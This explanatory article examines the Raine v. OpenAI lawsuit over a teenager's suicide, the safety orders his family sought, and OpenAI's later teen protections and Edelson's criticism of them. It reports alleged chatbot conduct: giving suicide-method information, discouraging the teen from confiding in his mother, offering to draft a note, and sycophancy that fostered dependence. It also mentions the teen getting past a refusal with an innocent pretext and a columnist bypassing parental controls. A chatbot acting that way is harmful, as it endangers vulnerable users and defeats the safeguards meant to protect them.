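# Jay Edelson's criticism of OpenAI's teen safety measures after the Raine lawsuit

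## The Raine lawsuit and the safety measures it asked the court to order

*Raine v. OpenAI* is a wrongful death lawsuit in the San Francisco County Superior Court. Matthew and Maria Raine, of Orange County, California, filed it on 26 August 2025 against OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Their son Adam had died by suicide on 11 April 2025, at 16, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. The Raines hold ChatGPT responsible for his death, and OpenAI denies that it was the cause. Starting on the day of the filing, OpenAI announced a series of safety measures, many of them for teenagers. The family's lead lawyer, Jay Edelson, publicly called these measures crisis management, though several resemble what the Raines had asked the court to order.

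### Edelson and the family's other lawyers

Edelson founded Edelson PC, a plaintiffs' law firm with offices in Chicago and San Francisco, and built his reputation on privacy cases. Roberts (2019), in *Big Tech Vs. Big Privacy Lawsuits*, profiled him for *Fortune* as a lawyer who directs his anger mostly at tech companies. His wins include a $650 million settlement with Facebook over its collection of templates of users' faces, which the plaintiffs said broke an Illinois law on biometric data. He told Lawdragon in *The Attorney Who's Been Ahead of Big Tech for Decades* (2026) that he also helped negotiate the $1.5 billion that the AI company Anthropic agreed to pay in a copyright case. His firm has its own laboratory of forensic engineers, set up after it lost a big case to an opponent that knew the technology better.

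The Tech Justice Law Project, a litigation and advocacy group led by Meetali Jain, brought the suit with Edelson PC. The group had already helped sue Character.AI, another chatbot company. Its press release for the filing, *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025), credits the nonprofit Center for Humane Technology with technical expertise.

Edelson has a stake in how the public sees OpenAI. He told Lawdragon that a win before a jury would have "huge impacts on OpenAI" and that his firm factors this into what a case is worth. Edelson PC reports on its website that it represents dozens of families in cases against AI companies, and it invites others to get in touch. These interests don't make his criticism wrong, but they are a reason to check it against the documents.

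### What the Raines allege

The family's account is in Edelson PC's *Raine v. OpenAI, Inc., Complaint* (2025). Adam started using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024 for schoolwork in geometry, chemistry and Spanish grammar. He also asked about universities and California's rules for teenage drivers. By late autumn he was writing about loneliness and numbness, and about the deaths of his grandmother and his dog. In December he brought up suicide. By March 2025 he was spending an average of 3.7 hours a day on ChatGPT.

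The Raines allege that over those months ChatGPT gave Adam information about suicide methods, discouraged him from confiding in his mother and offered to help him write a note. Their lawyers acknowledge that it also suggested he seek help and sometimes supplied crisis resources, but object that it then continued the conversation. Jain told *Rolling Stone* that "at no point did the system ever shut down the conversation", in a passage that Tech Justice Law Project's *TJLP in the News* (2025) reproduces. His parents found the chats only when they searched his devices after his death. OpenAI interprets the chats differently, and told the court in November 2025 that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reported.

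"The key way to win is to keep the cases simple," Edelson told Lawdragon, and he described this one as a product liability case at its core. The complaint contains seven causes of action, the separate legal grounds on which the Raines sue:

- strict liability for a defective design
- strict liability for failure to warn
- negligence in the design
- negligence in failing to warn
- violation of California's Unfair Competition Law
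- wrongful death, which is the parents' claim for their own loss
- a survival action, which carries on the claims Adam could have brought had he lived

Under strict liability, the Raines would have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused harm, but not that OpenAI was careless. California courts can find a design defective if the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if its risks outweigh its benefits. The Raines invoke both tests. They first have to establish that a chatbot counts as a product, which is a new question for the courts, though they had an encouraging precedent. The judge in a similar suit against Character.AI had let most of the claims proceed and had rejected the argument that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

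The lawsuit concerns GPT-4o, the ChatGPT model that Adam used, which OpenAI released in May 2024. Lawyers at Edelson PC wrote that his death was "not a glitch or unforeseen edge case" but the predictable result of deliberate choices. They name five features that they say OpenAI designed to make users dependent: a memory that stores personal details between conversations, human-like mannerisms, a tendency to flatter and agree, replies that prompt further replies, and availability at any hour. They also allege that Altman brought the launch forward to 13 May, one day before a Google event, and that OpenAI cut months of planned safety testing to a week. They read OpenAI's written rules for the model as contradictory. The rules required it to refuse self-harm requests, but also to "assume best intentions" and not to ask users what they meant.

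For part of this, the lawyers rely on OpenAI's own test results. In August 2025 the company published a system card, a report on a model's testing, for its newer model GPT-5. The card also included scores for GPT-4o. In the category of self-harm instructions, GPT-4o scored 100 percent when testers asked it a single harmful question and 73.5 percent over conversations of several turns. The lawyers infer that OpenAI had originally tested GPT-4o almost entirely with single questions, although people use it in long conversations. These scores do not establish what happened in Adam's chats, but the drop is large and occurs in the kind of use that the Raines describe.

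The appropriate remedy also depends on whether the harm came from design or malfunction. A company can repair a malfunction without changing the rest of the product. But if the Raines are right that GPT-4o worked as OpenAI intended, new settings around the model would not remove the cause of the harm.

### What OpenAI could detect and what it could stop

Edelson's later criticism relies heavily on the complaint's allegation that OpenAI already had the means to detect and stop a conversation like Adam's but did not use them.

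According to Edelson PC, OpenAI's moderation software scored every message and image for the probability that it involved self-harm, violence or sexual content. It flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 181 with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. The rate rose from two or three flagged messages a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. Adam mentioned suicide 213 times, and ChatGPT's replies mentioned it 1,275 times. ChatGPT's memory had recorded that he was 16.

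These figures come from the plaintiffs, and the complaint doesn't explain how they obtained the scores. OpenAI could also point out that just over half of the flags (196 of 377) carried a confidence of 50% or less, so a rule that ended a conversation at every flag would often have acted on messages that the software rated as doubtful. The figures also don't show how often the software flags harmless messages from other people. Still, the 23 messages scored above 90%, from a user whose age was on record, are hard to attribute to an oversensitive filter.

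OpenAI's software scored the last image that Adam uploaded, on the night he died, at 0% for self-harm risk. The Raines see this as a safety failure, since it followed months of warning signs. But it also counts against their lawyers' statement that the system had "every capability needed to identify a high-risk user", because the software missed the most urgent case. The lawyers answer that OpenAI could also analyse whole conversations for patterns such as growing isolation. They write that such an analysis "would have revealed" the danger, which suggests that OpenAI did not run one on Adam's chats, or at least that the lawyers have no evidence it did.

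The lawyers cite ChatGPT's copyright refusals as evidence that OpenAI could have stopped the conversations. ChatGPT declines to provide the full text of *Empire of AI*, Karen Hao's book about OpenAI, because the book is under copyright. It also refused Adam when he asked for a picture of a famous person. Requests about suicide, by contrast, fell under an instruction to "take extra care". The lawyers argue that OpenAI therefore knew how to build a firm refusal and chose to use it for song lyrics and film scripts but not for self-harm. Under the risk-benefit test, the comparison also serves as evidence that a safer design was feasible.

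The comparison is good, but it proves less than the lawyers want it to. In their examples, ChatGPT refuses one request, and the user can then type another. The refusal of Adam's picture even ended with an offer of other help. The examples therefore support firmer refusals more than they support automatically ending a conversation. A request for the text of a named book is also easier to recognise than a question about self-harm, which can come with an innocent explanation. By the lawyers' own account, Adam once got past ChatGPT's initial resistance by giving such an explanation.

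### The eight orders

Besides damages, the Raines asked for an injunction, a court order that makes a defendant do something or stop doing it. Edelson told the Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT pulled teen into a ‘dark and hopeless place’* (2025) that the family "wants this to never happen again to anybody else". Item 4 of the complaint's closing list of requests, the prayer for relief, sets out eight things that OpenAI would have to do:

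- (a) Verify the age of ChatGPT's users. Age verification means proof, such as an identity document, as opposed to an estimate.
- (b) Require a parent's consent before a minor uses ChatGPT, and give parents controls over the minor's use.
- (c) End a conversation automatically when it turns to self-harm or suicide methods.
- (d) Report to the parents whenever a minor expresses suicidal thoughts.
- (e) Build in refusals of questions about self-harm and suicide methods that no user can get around.
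- (f) Display clear, prominent warnings about the risk of psychological dependency.
- (g) Stop marketing ChatGPT to minors without appropriate safety disclosures.
- (h) Submit to an audit every quarter by an independent monitor, who would check compliance.

Edelson PC's *Raine v. OpenAI, Inc., First Amended Complaint*, from October 2025, repeats all eight.

Only the orders on parental consent, reports to parents and marketing are specific to minors. Automatic endings, firm refusals and dependency warnings would also apply to adults, so the family was asking for changes to ChatGPT for all users. Many of the other orders depend on age verification, since OpenAI cannot seek consent from the parents of a user it believes is an adult. In Adam's case, though, the lack of an identity check may have mattered less than the complaint implies, because his age was already in ChatGPT's memory. Parental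 consent might not have changed much either, since a parent could easily have agreed to a homework tool. A report to his parents in December 2024, or a conversation that ended, would have addressed what the Raines describe more directly.

The requested order does not specify what would count as proof of age, or how certain OpenAI would have to be before alerting a parent. The complaint says elsewhere that a reasonable system, given the evidence of Adam's intent, would have suggested that he seek help, alerted the authorities and ended the discussion. The requested order on ending conversations covers only the last of these. Mandatory reports to parents would also conflict with OpenAI's position on privacy. According to the Los Angeles Times, the company said on the day of the filing that it does not refer self-harm cases to law enforcement, out of respect for users' privacy. The requested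 reports would go to parents rather than the police, but a rule with no exceptions would leave OpenAI no discretion about when to make them.

All eight orders depend on the claim under the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. The Raines bring this claim against the OpenAI companies but not Altman. Among other grounds, their lawyers cite a California statute that, with limited exceptions, requires a parent's involvement in a minor's mental health treatment or counselling. They argue that ChatGPT was in effect counselling Adam and bypassed that protection. As they drafted the case, winning only the product claims would get the family money but none of the orders.

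Hendrix (2025), in *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, noted a further demand that appears in the body of the complaint but not among the eight. The Raines want OpenAI to delete models and training data built from conversations with Adam and other minors if it obtained those conversations without appropriate safeguards, and to keep auditable records of where its data comes from.

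In the Raines' negligence claim, the lawyers at Edelson PC wrote that a reasonable company would have built GPT-4o with parental controls, age checks and hard stops for conversations about self-harm and suicide. Edelson could hardly object to such measures in principle when OpenAI began to promise them, so the dispute is over their form, their timing and whether they are enough. The Raines asked for verified ages and compulsory parental consent rather than optional settings, and they say the protections should have been in place before Adam opened an account. They also asked for ChatGPT to refuse and automatically end conversations about self-harm and suicide, which would protect teenagers whose parents, like Adam's, know nothing about the conversations.

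## August to early September 2025: OpenAI's first promises and Edelson's call to withdraw GPT-4o

### The post of 26 August

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), a blog post about users in distress that did not name Adam. OpenAI wrote that it had planned to share more after its next major update, but that "recent heartbreaking cases" had made it important to do so sooner.

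Much of the post describes safeguards that ChatGPT already had. Since early 2023 OpenAI had trained its models not to give self-harm instructions, to respond with sympathy, and to refer Americans who expressed suicidal intent to the 988 crisis line. Separate software (classifiers) blocked replies that went against this training, with stronger protections for minors. If a user seemed to be planning to harm someone else, a small team reviewed the conversation and could ban the account, but OpenAI described no such review for self-harm.

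OpenAI then admitted that the safeguards are less reliable in long conversations, where "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". In its example, ChatGPT points a user to a hotline at the first mention of suicide, but many messages later gives an answer it should have withheld. The Raines allege something close to this. OpenAI also acknowledged that its classifiers had let some content through, usually because they rated it as less severe than it was. The complaint describes a similar error, the 0% risk score for Adam's last image, although that was a picture he uploaded and not a reply from ChatGPT.

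OpenAI promised to make its safeguards hold up in long conversations and to adjust the thresholds at which classifiers block a reply. It was also researching how ChatGPT could respond properly if someone expressed suicidal intent in one chat and later started another. It planned to add one-click access to emergency services and said parental controls would come "soon". Its more tentative ideas included a network of therapists whom people could reach through ChatGPT and a trusted contact whom ChatGPT could alert in severe cases. OpenAI gave no dates and did not offer to end conversations about self-harm automatically, which the Raines had requested.

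### Edelson's first reactions

Edelson's first public remarks were mostly about how OpenAI had released GPT-4o. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Admits Safety Controls ‘Degrade,’ As Wrongful Death Lawsuit Grabs Headlines* quotes his posts on X from 26 August. He wrote that the Raines expected to show a jury that OpenAI's own safety team had objected to the release, and that Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, had quit over it. Sutskever left a day after the launch, but he had also led a failed attempt to remove Altman about six months earlier, so the date alone doesn't establish why he left.

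The next day, Edelson told CNBC's *Squawk Box* that the family's legal team had tested different chatbots and found the problem worse in GPT-4o, and worse still in the paid version, which Adam had used. He also said the team was talking to state attorneys from both parties about regulation. Gizmodo's account gives no figures or methods for the tests, so they are weak evidence, but they help explain why Edelson later demanded the withdrawal of GPT-4o in particular.

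### The 120-day plan

On 2 September OpenAI followed up with *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), which previewed its work for the next 120 days, to 31 December. OpenAI said it would try to launch "as many of these improvements as possible this year", but did not commit to launching them all.

The main technical change was safety routing. OpenAI planned to switch some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model like GPT-5-thinking, whichever model the user had chosen. ChatGPT already had a router that picked between fast chat models and reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. OpenAI had trained its reasoning models with deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason about written safety rules before it replies. According to OpenAI's tests, these models followed the rules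 more consistently and were harder to manipulate. Their resistance to manipulation is relevant to Adam's case because the complaint describes him getting past a refusal with an innocent explanation.

Figures that OpenAI published later partly support this reasoning. In OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.1, GPT-5-thinking scored 97.9 percent on self-harm instructions, compared with 85.8 percent for the August version of GPT-5 Instant, the faster everyday model. On a separate mental health test, GPT-5-thinking scored 46.6 percent and GPT-5 Instant 25.1 percent, so even the reasoning model failed more than half the time. OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant in October, and the new version scored 94.4 percent on the mental health test. This suggests that training a model specifically for these conversations helped more than giving it time to reason. OpenAI changed its routing accordingly, and said in an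 October document on user safety that it would now send sensitive conversations to GPT-5 Instant if the user had selected a non-reasoning model or the automatic setting.

OpenAI began testing the routing system in late September. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that routing works message by message and that each switch is temporary. ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

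OpenAI also promised parental controls within a month. Parents would be able to link their account to a teenager's (minimum age 13), turn off features such as memory, and receive a message if ChatGPT detected acute distress. OpenAI was also assembling a council of experts in mental health, youth development and human-computer interaction. The council would advise on these and later safeguards, but OpenAI wrote that it remained accountable for the decisions. The company already had a network of more than 250 physicians, over 90 of whom had contributed to its research on how models should behave in mental health contexts.

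Ryan McBain, a RAND Corporation researcher who had just led a study of chatbots' answers about suicide, was more measured than Edelson. He found the parental controls and the routing encouraging, but called them "incremental steps" in The Independent's *OpenAI and Meta say they're fixing AI chatbots to better respond* (2025). He said that without independent benchmarks, clinical testing and enforceable standards, the public was still relying on companies to regulate themselves.

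### Edelson's answer

Edelson dismissed the plan as "vague promises to do better" from a "crisis management team trying to change the subject", according to the Associated Press report in Claims Journal's *OpenAI And Meta Say They’re Fixing AI Chatbots to Better Respond* (2025). He wanted Altman to vouch "unequivocally" for ChatGPT's safety or "immediately pull it from the market". Quartz also quotes him accusing Altman of "hiding behind the company’s blog" and saying that "OpenAI doesn’t need an expert panel to tell it that ChatGPT 4o is dangerous."

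Claims Journal dates Edelson's statement to Tuesday 2 September, and Quartz dates it to Wednesday the 3rd. Tuesday is almost certainly right for the main part, because Graziosi (2025), in *ChatGPT to get parental controls*, quoted a statement that Edelson had given the Washington Post on Tuesday. *The Independent* published that article at 4:28 a.m. British time on Wednesday, when it was still Tuesday evening in the United States. Quartz may have dated the same statement a day late, or received a second version. The wording does differ, with Graziosi quoting Edelson as calling GPT-4o "a known dangerous product" and Quartz giving the more careful "a product we believe poses clear risks".

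The charge of crisis management is partly fair. OpenAI published the first post on the day of the lawsuit and acknowledged that recent cases had affected its timing. Tech Justice Law Project, the Raines' co-counsel, later overstated the case by claiming that OpenAI began to implement basic safety measures only after the group's clients spoke up. OpenAI had written about its aims for users' wellbeing in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) on 4 August, three weeks before the suit, and Gizmodo reports that the company announced break reminders that month. OpenAI also says it started work on the parental controls and the expert council earlier in the year, though there is only its word for this. The lawsuit may have sped up the measures without being their only cause, and measures announced to protect a company's reputation can still be useful.

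Edelson argues that OpenAI knows GPT-4o is dangerous and should therefore withdraw it. On this view, promising improvements over several months leaves people exposed to that danger until the improvements arrive.

### What OpenAI knew about GPT-4o

Most of the evidence that OpenAI knew of a danger comes from OpenAI itself. The *Raine v. OpenAI* complaint relies on GPT-4o's self-harm test scores in the GPT-5 system card, which fell from 100 percent on single questions to 73.5 percent on multi-turn conversations. Test designers often choose difficult cases, so the lower score doesn't mean that the model failed in a quarter of real conversations about self-harm. The two tests may also have differed in ways other than length.

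OpenAI published the card almost four months after Adam died, so the lower score alone cannot show what the company knew while he was using ChatGPT, which is a real gap for the lawsuit. But Edelson's call for withdrawal was about people still using GPT-4o in September, after OpenAI had published the result.

OpenAI's later testing supports the lawyers' objection to single questions. Before it launched GPT-5.3 Instant, OpenAI introduced tests in which a simulated user responds to the model's answers over a long exchange. It said these were more rigorous than its earlier multi-turn tests, which used a fixed dialogue, and better at finding problems that emerge only over time.

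Before updating GPT-4o in April 2025, OpenAI had also discussed the model's tendency to flatter users but did not test for it, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*. The update made GPT-4o excessively agreeable, and OpenAI soon reversed it. Adam had died before the update, so it cannot have harmed him, but the earlier discussions are evidence that the company knew of a tendency that the Raines call a defect.

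In its post of 26 August, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 had reduced poor responses in mental health emergencies by more than 25% compared with GPT-4o. This shows that OpenAI believed it had a safer model and was still offering the older one. Whether GPT-4o was dangerous enough to withdraw is harder to judge, because that depends on how often it failed people at risk, and a relative figure doesn't show how often either model failed.

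### Withdrawing a model or repairing it

Recalls are a common remedy for dangerous products, and The Capitol Forum's *It's Time to Hold AI Companies Liable* (June 2026) recommends them for AI companies too. OpenAI could also withdraw a model quickly. It reversed the April update about a week after releasing it, according to a profile on Edelson PC's website. Gizmodo reports that the company took GPT-4o offline in August when GPT-5 became the default, then restored it for paying users after some protested that they had formed an emotional connection with it. So Edelson was asking for something OpenAI had done a few weeks earlier. The paying users who got the model back were the group for whom his team said the problem was worst.

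There is a reasonable case for repair, though. OpenAI runs ChatGPT on its own servers and can change it for everyone at once, whereas a carmaker has to get its cars back. Withdrawing GPT-4o would also have taken it from people who found it helpful, and the sudden loss might have distressed some of them. The August protests show that people valued the model, but they are weaker evidence that it was good for them, because emotional dependence is one of the harms the Raines attribute to its design. Withdrawal also wouldn't have left anyone without a chatbot, because GPT-5 was already available.

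A bigger problem for the repair argument is that OpenAI mostly improved GPT-5, not GPT-4o. In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025), OpenAI reported that work with more than 170 mental health experts had cut the default model's unsatisfactory responses by 65 to 80%. The Decoder reports from the same results that the updated GPT-5 gave 39 to 52% fewer problematic answers than GPT-4o. This large improvement in under two months counts against the idea that only withdrawal could make ChatGPT safer, but anyone who stayed with GPT-4o missed most of the benefit.

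Safety routing was the main exception, since it applied whichever model a person had selected. For GPT-4o users, it amounted to a partial withdrawal of the model, limited to messages that OpenAI's software recognised as sensitive. It was only as useful as that software was accurate, and OpenAI had just acknowledged that its classifiers could underestimate severity. Routing might well have worked at times with Adam, given the 23 messages that scored above 90% for self-harm, but OpenAI did not specify in its plan what score would trigger a switch to another model.

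Edelson also did not make clear whether he wanted OpenAI to withdraw GPT-4o or all of ChatGPT. He called GPT-4o dangerous, but his ultimatum to Altman was about ChatGPT. Withdrawing only GPT-4o is much easier to defend, because his evidence was about that model and taking all of ChatGPT offline would have affected everyone who used it for schoolwork or office work. Neither demand is among the eight orders the Raines requested, which would change ChatGPT but leave it on the market. The choice he offered Altman was also unrealistic. OpenAI had already admitted in a post that its safeguards could fail, so an unequivocal assurance of safety would have contradicted that post and given the Raines' lawyers something to use in court.

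### The cost of waiting

Edelson is right that OpenAI's timetable left a gap. Between the plan of 2 September and the end of the month, paying users could choose GPT-4o while neither safety routing nor parental controls were fully in place. The gap was narrower than he implied, since GPT-5 was the default and ChatGPT continued to refer users to crisis lines. But OpenAI could have removed GPT-4o at once for users it knew to be under 18 and kept it available to adults, a step its plan did not include. OpenAI said it was already adding protections when it knew a user's age, and ChatGPT's memory had recorded Adam's.

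"Vague" fits the promised trusted contact feature better than the parental controls. OpenAI had described the controls and set a deadline, which it met by launching them on 29 September. It had not set a deadline for the trusted contact feature or settled its design. OpenAI began offering that feature to adults on 7 May 2026, more than eight months after first raising the idea, as it announced in *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026).

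OpenAI also set no deadline or target for its promise to strengthen safeguards in long conversations, the promise closest to the Raines' allegations. In October, it reported over 95% reliability in longer, more challenging conversations. In 2026, it reported that giving GPT-5.5 Instant short summaries of safety-related context had improved the model's safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases by 39%. It still described recognising risk that becomes clear only over time as "a difficult, long-term challenge".

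## Mid-September to early October 2025: age prediction, parental controls and Edelson's verdict

### Altman's essay of 16 September

On 16 September 2025 Matthew Raine testified about Adam's death before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. Hours earlier, OpenAI had announced new protections for teenagers, as O'Brien reported in *ChatGPT went from homework helper to confidant to ‘suicide coach,’ parents testify* (2025). Josh Golin, who runs the children's advocacy group Fairplay and is outside the lawsuit, told O'Brien that this was a common tactic in the industry: "a big, splashy announcement right on the eve of a hearing". His criticism is similar to Edelson's charge of crisis management. The timing looks deliberate, although OpenAI had already promised parental controls by the end of the month, so some news in September was due anyway.

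As part of the announcement, Sam Altman (2025) described three principles in the essay *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* and admitted that they conflict. On privacy, he wanted conversations with AI to have legal protection like that for talks with a doctor or lawyer, with exceptions for the gravest risks, such as a threat to someone's life. On freedom, he wanted OpenAI to "treat our adult users like adults" within broad limits. For teenagers, he ranked safety above privacy and freedom.

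ChatGPT would not flirt with users under 18 or discuss suicide or self-harm with them, even in creative writing. If a minor had suicidal thoughts, OpenAI would try to contact the parents. If it could not reach them and harm was imminent, it would contact the authorities. For minors, this reversed the company's earlier policy of not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement.

Altman's statement about contacting parents nearly matched what the Raines had asked the court to order. But OpenAI's other post that day promised alerts only for "acute distress", and the company launched that narrower version two weeks later. The ban on helping teenagers with creative writing about suicide also targets the kind of innocent explanation that Adam allegedly gave. Altman would still allow adults to get that help, so the stricter rule would protect a teenager only if OpenAI knew that the user was one.

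### The age prediction plan

OpenAI's answer to that problem was age prediction, software that estimates whether someone is under 18 from how they use ChatGPT. Under the company's plan, described in *Building towards age prediction* (2025), anyone the software judged to be under 18 would automatically get the teen version, which blocks graphic sexual content among other things. The software would also apply the teen settings if it was unsure or had too little information, and an adult could then prove their age to remove them. Altman said OpenAI might ask for an identity document "in some cases or countries", and called this a worthwhile compromise of adults' privacy.

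The default is sensible because depriving a teenager of protection by mistake is much worse than making an adult prove their age. But it only helps when the age estimate is uncertain, so it does nothing for a 15-year-old whom the software classifies as an adult with high confidence. OpenAI gave no figures on how often it expected that to happen.

In *Teen Safety is the Price of Admission for OpenAI and Its Peers* (2025), Vaishnavi J, who advises companies on youth safety and used to lead youth policy at Meta, asked how accurate age prediction would need to be and how teenagers or parents could contest a wrong result. She credited OpenAI with being candid about the conflict between safety and privacy, but pointed out that ChatGPT has few other barriers, such as credit card checks, to catch prediction errors. Prediction also reduces privacy, because the software has to analyse how people behave.

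The Raines had asked for mandatory age verification, which would catch more teenagers but require every adult to prove their age too. Age prediction might have been enough for a user like Adam, whose age ChatGPT already had on record. The more immediate weakness was that OpenAI's plan had no launch date. OpenAI began rolling out age prediction on 20 January 2026, according to *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users* (Panzer, 2026). In the meantime, it told families to rely on parental controls.

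### How the parental controls worked

OpenAI launched the controls on 29 September and explained them in *Introducing parental controls* (2025). Either the parent, who needs a ChatGPT account, or the teenager can send an invitation, and the controls don't take effect until the other accepts.

Once the two accounts are linked, the teenager's account automatically gets extra limits that reduce graphic content, viral challenges, extreme beauty ideals, and sexual, romantic or violent roleplay. Only a parent can switch the limits off. OpenAI did not list conversations about suicide among the restricted content, although Altman had promised two weeks earlier to ban them for minors.

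Parents can also choose to:

- set quiet hours when the teenager cannot use ChatGPT
- turn off voice mode
- turn off memory
- remove image generation
- keep the teenager's conversations out of the training of future models

Two of these settings affect features that the Raines blame for Adam's dependence. Turning off memory stops ChatGPT from carrying personal details from one conversation to another, and quiet hours limit its round-the-clock availability. Parents could not turn off the other three features that the complaint names, such as flattery. Fairplay (2025) had objected on 16 September that labelling something a teen version "does not make it safe for teens".

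The distress alert is the part most closely related to what happened to Adam. If OpenAI's software detects signs that a teenager may be thinking about self-harm, a small team of trained people reviews the situation. If they see signs of acute distress, they contact the parent by email, text message and phone notification, unless the parent has opted out. OpenAI accepted that it would sometimes raise a false alarm but said this was better than staying silent. It was still working out when to call emergency services if it could not reach a parent.

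Parents cannot read the conversations. Lauren Jonas, OpenAI's head of youth wellbeing, said that the alerts should tell parents enough to talk to their child while respecting the child's privacy, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Launches Parental Controls for ChatGPT After Teen’s Death* (2025). Sharing a teenager's exact words could also make things worse, and Platformer's *ChatGPT adds parental controls* gives the example of a gay teenager whose distress comes partly from an unsupportive family. Parents can ask OpenAI for some further details, such as the times of the conversations or whether their child might be a risk to others.

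Human review should reduce false alarms, but it takes time, and OpenAI did not publish a time limit for reviews or say how serious the signs had to be. Adam's messages had been flagged, so a reviewer would probably have seen them if his account had been linked to a parent's.

That condition is the main weakness. The Raines thought of ChatGPT as a study aid and had no particular reason to set up controls. A HeraldNet column cites a 2025 study in which only about 47 percent of parents used smartphone parental controls. Those who didn't often found them hard to set up. ChatGPT's controls also require the teenager's agreement, so their use could well be lower. A teenager can unlink the account at any time. The parent then gets a notice, which gives them a reason to ask why, but the alerts stop.

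OpenAI warned that its guardrails are "not foolproof and can be bypassed" by someone trying to get around them. It advised parents to talk to their teenagers about using AI.

### Edelson's verdict

Edelson told the technology site Ars Technica on 30 September, the day after the launch, that some of the changes would help but that they came "far too late". He also said that the safeguards had large gaps and that OpenAI was asking for trust it had not earned. He was criticising the package as a whole rather than age prediction in particular.

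This was a little milder than his reaction four weeks earlier, when OpenAI had only announced the controls and he called its response "vague promises and public relations", as Quartz reported.

He is right that the controls came late. ChatGPT had been available since late 2022, and OpenAI accepted users from the age of 13. Jonas told reporters that the company had "felt urgency around this for a while", but that makes the delay harder to explain. OpenAI launched the controls 34 days after the Raines sued. Either it had already done much of the work, as it says, or the work was quick, so it could probably have offered the controls sooner.

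The safeguards also have real gaps, some of which OpenAI acknowledged, but they can still be worth having. Platformer said the alerts "could absolutely save lives" and noted that no other chatbot company had introduced them, though it also complained that the controls push part of the responsibility onto parents.

Edelson's point about trust is harder for OpenAI to answer, because the company writes the detection software, employs the reviewers and decides what counts as acute distress. It published no figures at launch on how many teenagers in danger the system would miss. Edelson has an interest in making the public distrust OpenAI before a trial, but outsiders had no way to check how well the alerts worked. The independent monitor the Raines had requested would have been one remedy.

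### What Matthew Raine told the Senate

The family's position was stricter than Edelson's remarks to Ars Technica. In his written testimony, *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots*, Matthew Raine (2025) made "one request" of OpenAI, that it guarantee to families that ChatGPT is safe or, if it could not, withdraw GPT-4o that day. Raine named the model to withdraw, unlike Edelson in his ultimatum to Altman, but the guarantee he asked for is just as unrealistic.

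Raine also objected to the 120-day plan, saying that a company that had rushed its safety testing in a week now needed months to protect children. The contrast is effective, but it doesn't mean OpenAI should have hurried the new safeguards, since a barely tested distress alert would be open to the same criticism as GPT-4o. His argument is a better case for withdrawing the model while OpenAI developed the safeguards.

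He told the senators that OpenAI knew which users were at risk and did not call their parents. He cited an estimate from Altman that each week 1,500 people might talk to ChatGPT about suicide before taking their own lives. The estimate doesn't mean that OpenAI can identify those people, although the flags on Adam's messages suggest that it could have identified some of them. By the end of the month, OpenAI could contact parents, but only those with a linked account.

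In October, responding to senators' further questions in *Questions for the Record*, Raine acknowledged "some limited new safeguards" but remained concerned that safety was an afterthought for OpenAI. He wrote that ChatGPT should not discuss self-harm with minors at all. He also called it offensive and ineffective to shift responsibility to parents for a product whose design endangers its users. In his view, his family had faced both a lack of parental controls and a product that was unsafe without them, and the launch addressed only the first problem.

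In one answer, he wrote that the family would never have let Adam use ChatGPT if they had known it could foster emotional dependency, which supports the case for warnings. A clear warning would also make a parent's consent more meaningful.

Raine supported his doubts with a test by Geoffrey Fowler, a *Washington Post* columnist, who got around the new controls within minutes and published his findings on 2 October. Fowler concluded that parents need companies to "bake safety into their products", not just offer "half-baked settings". One adult's deliberate attempt can't show how often teenagers would succeed. In *Testing OpenAI Parental Controls Parental Controls*, Lyonne Zhu described a series of tests she ran with a simulated teen account for the Family Online Safety Institute, a nonprofit. Some safeguards worked as intended, but she also found significant gaps, including delayed enforcement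 and exposure to risky content.

### Child safety groups, suicide prevention experts and angry adults

Some child safety groups were more welcoming. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, which reviews technology for families, called the controls "a good starting point" that works best alongside family rules and regular conversations. OpenAI had consulted his organisation on the design and printed his comment in its launch post, so his assessment was not wholly independent. On 23 October Common Sense Media (2025) rated ChatGPT "High Risk" overall. It acknowledged that the guardrails had improved, but advised against teenagers using the chatbot for mental health advice. CHILD USA, a child protection group, saw "a meaningful shift" but noted that families have to opt in and that the detection is imperfect.

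A coalition of suicide prevention clinicians, researchers and people with experience of suicidal thoughts wrote an open letter to OpenAI and other chatbot companies. The psychologist Ursula Whiteside, a member of the coalition, described the letter in an interview in *Making Chatbots Safe For Suicidal Patients* (Frances, 2025). The coalition commended the parental controls and age prediction but called them "not nearly enough". It wanted chatbots to state that they are machines whenever someone mentions suicidal thoughts, and to keep directing people to trusted humans and crisis lines. It also asked for specific protections for young people.

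The experts agree with Edelson that OpenAI should do more, but they don't want all the same measures as the Raines. Whiteside told Frances that chatbots must always refuse to give information about suicide methods, which supports the family's request for firm refusals. But she wants a chatbot to stay with someone in acute crisis, connect them to the 988 line and offer simple steps to reduce their distress in the meantime. Automatically ending the conversation could cut off that help. J similarly worried that abrupt refusals may leave a teenager feeling dismissed and send them somewhere riskier.

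The coalition also urged companies to avoid "carceral responses", meaning police involvement or detention. This conflicts with Altman's promise to contact the authorities as a last resort, and with a similar expectation in the Raines' complaint. The letter points out that most suicidal crises are brief. The speed of a distress alert therefore matters, and OpenAI had made no commitment on it.

Many adults thought OpenAI had already gone too far. They were angry mainly about safety routing, which now sometimes replaced GPT-4o in the middle of a conversation, even for users who were paying for that model. Some accused the company of treating adults like children and making the service worse, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system parental controls on ChatGPT*.

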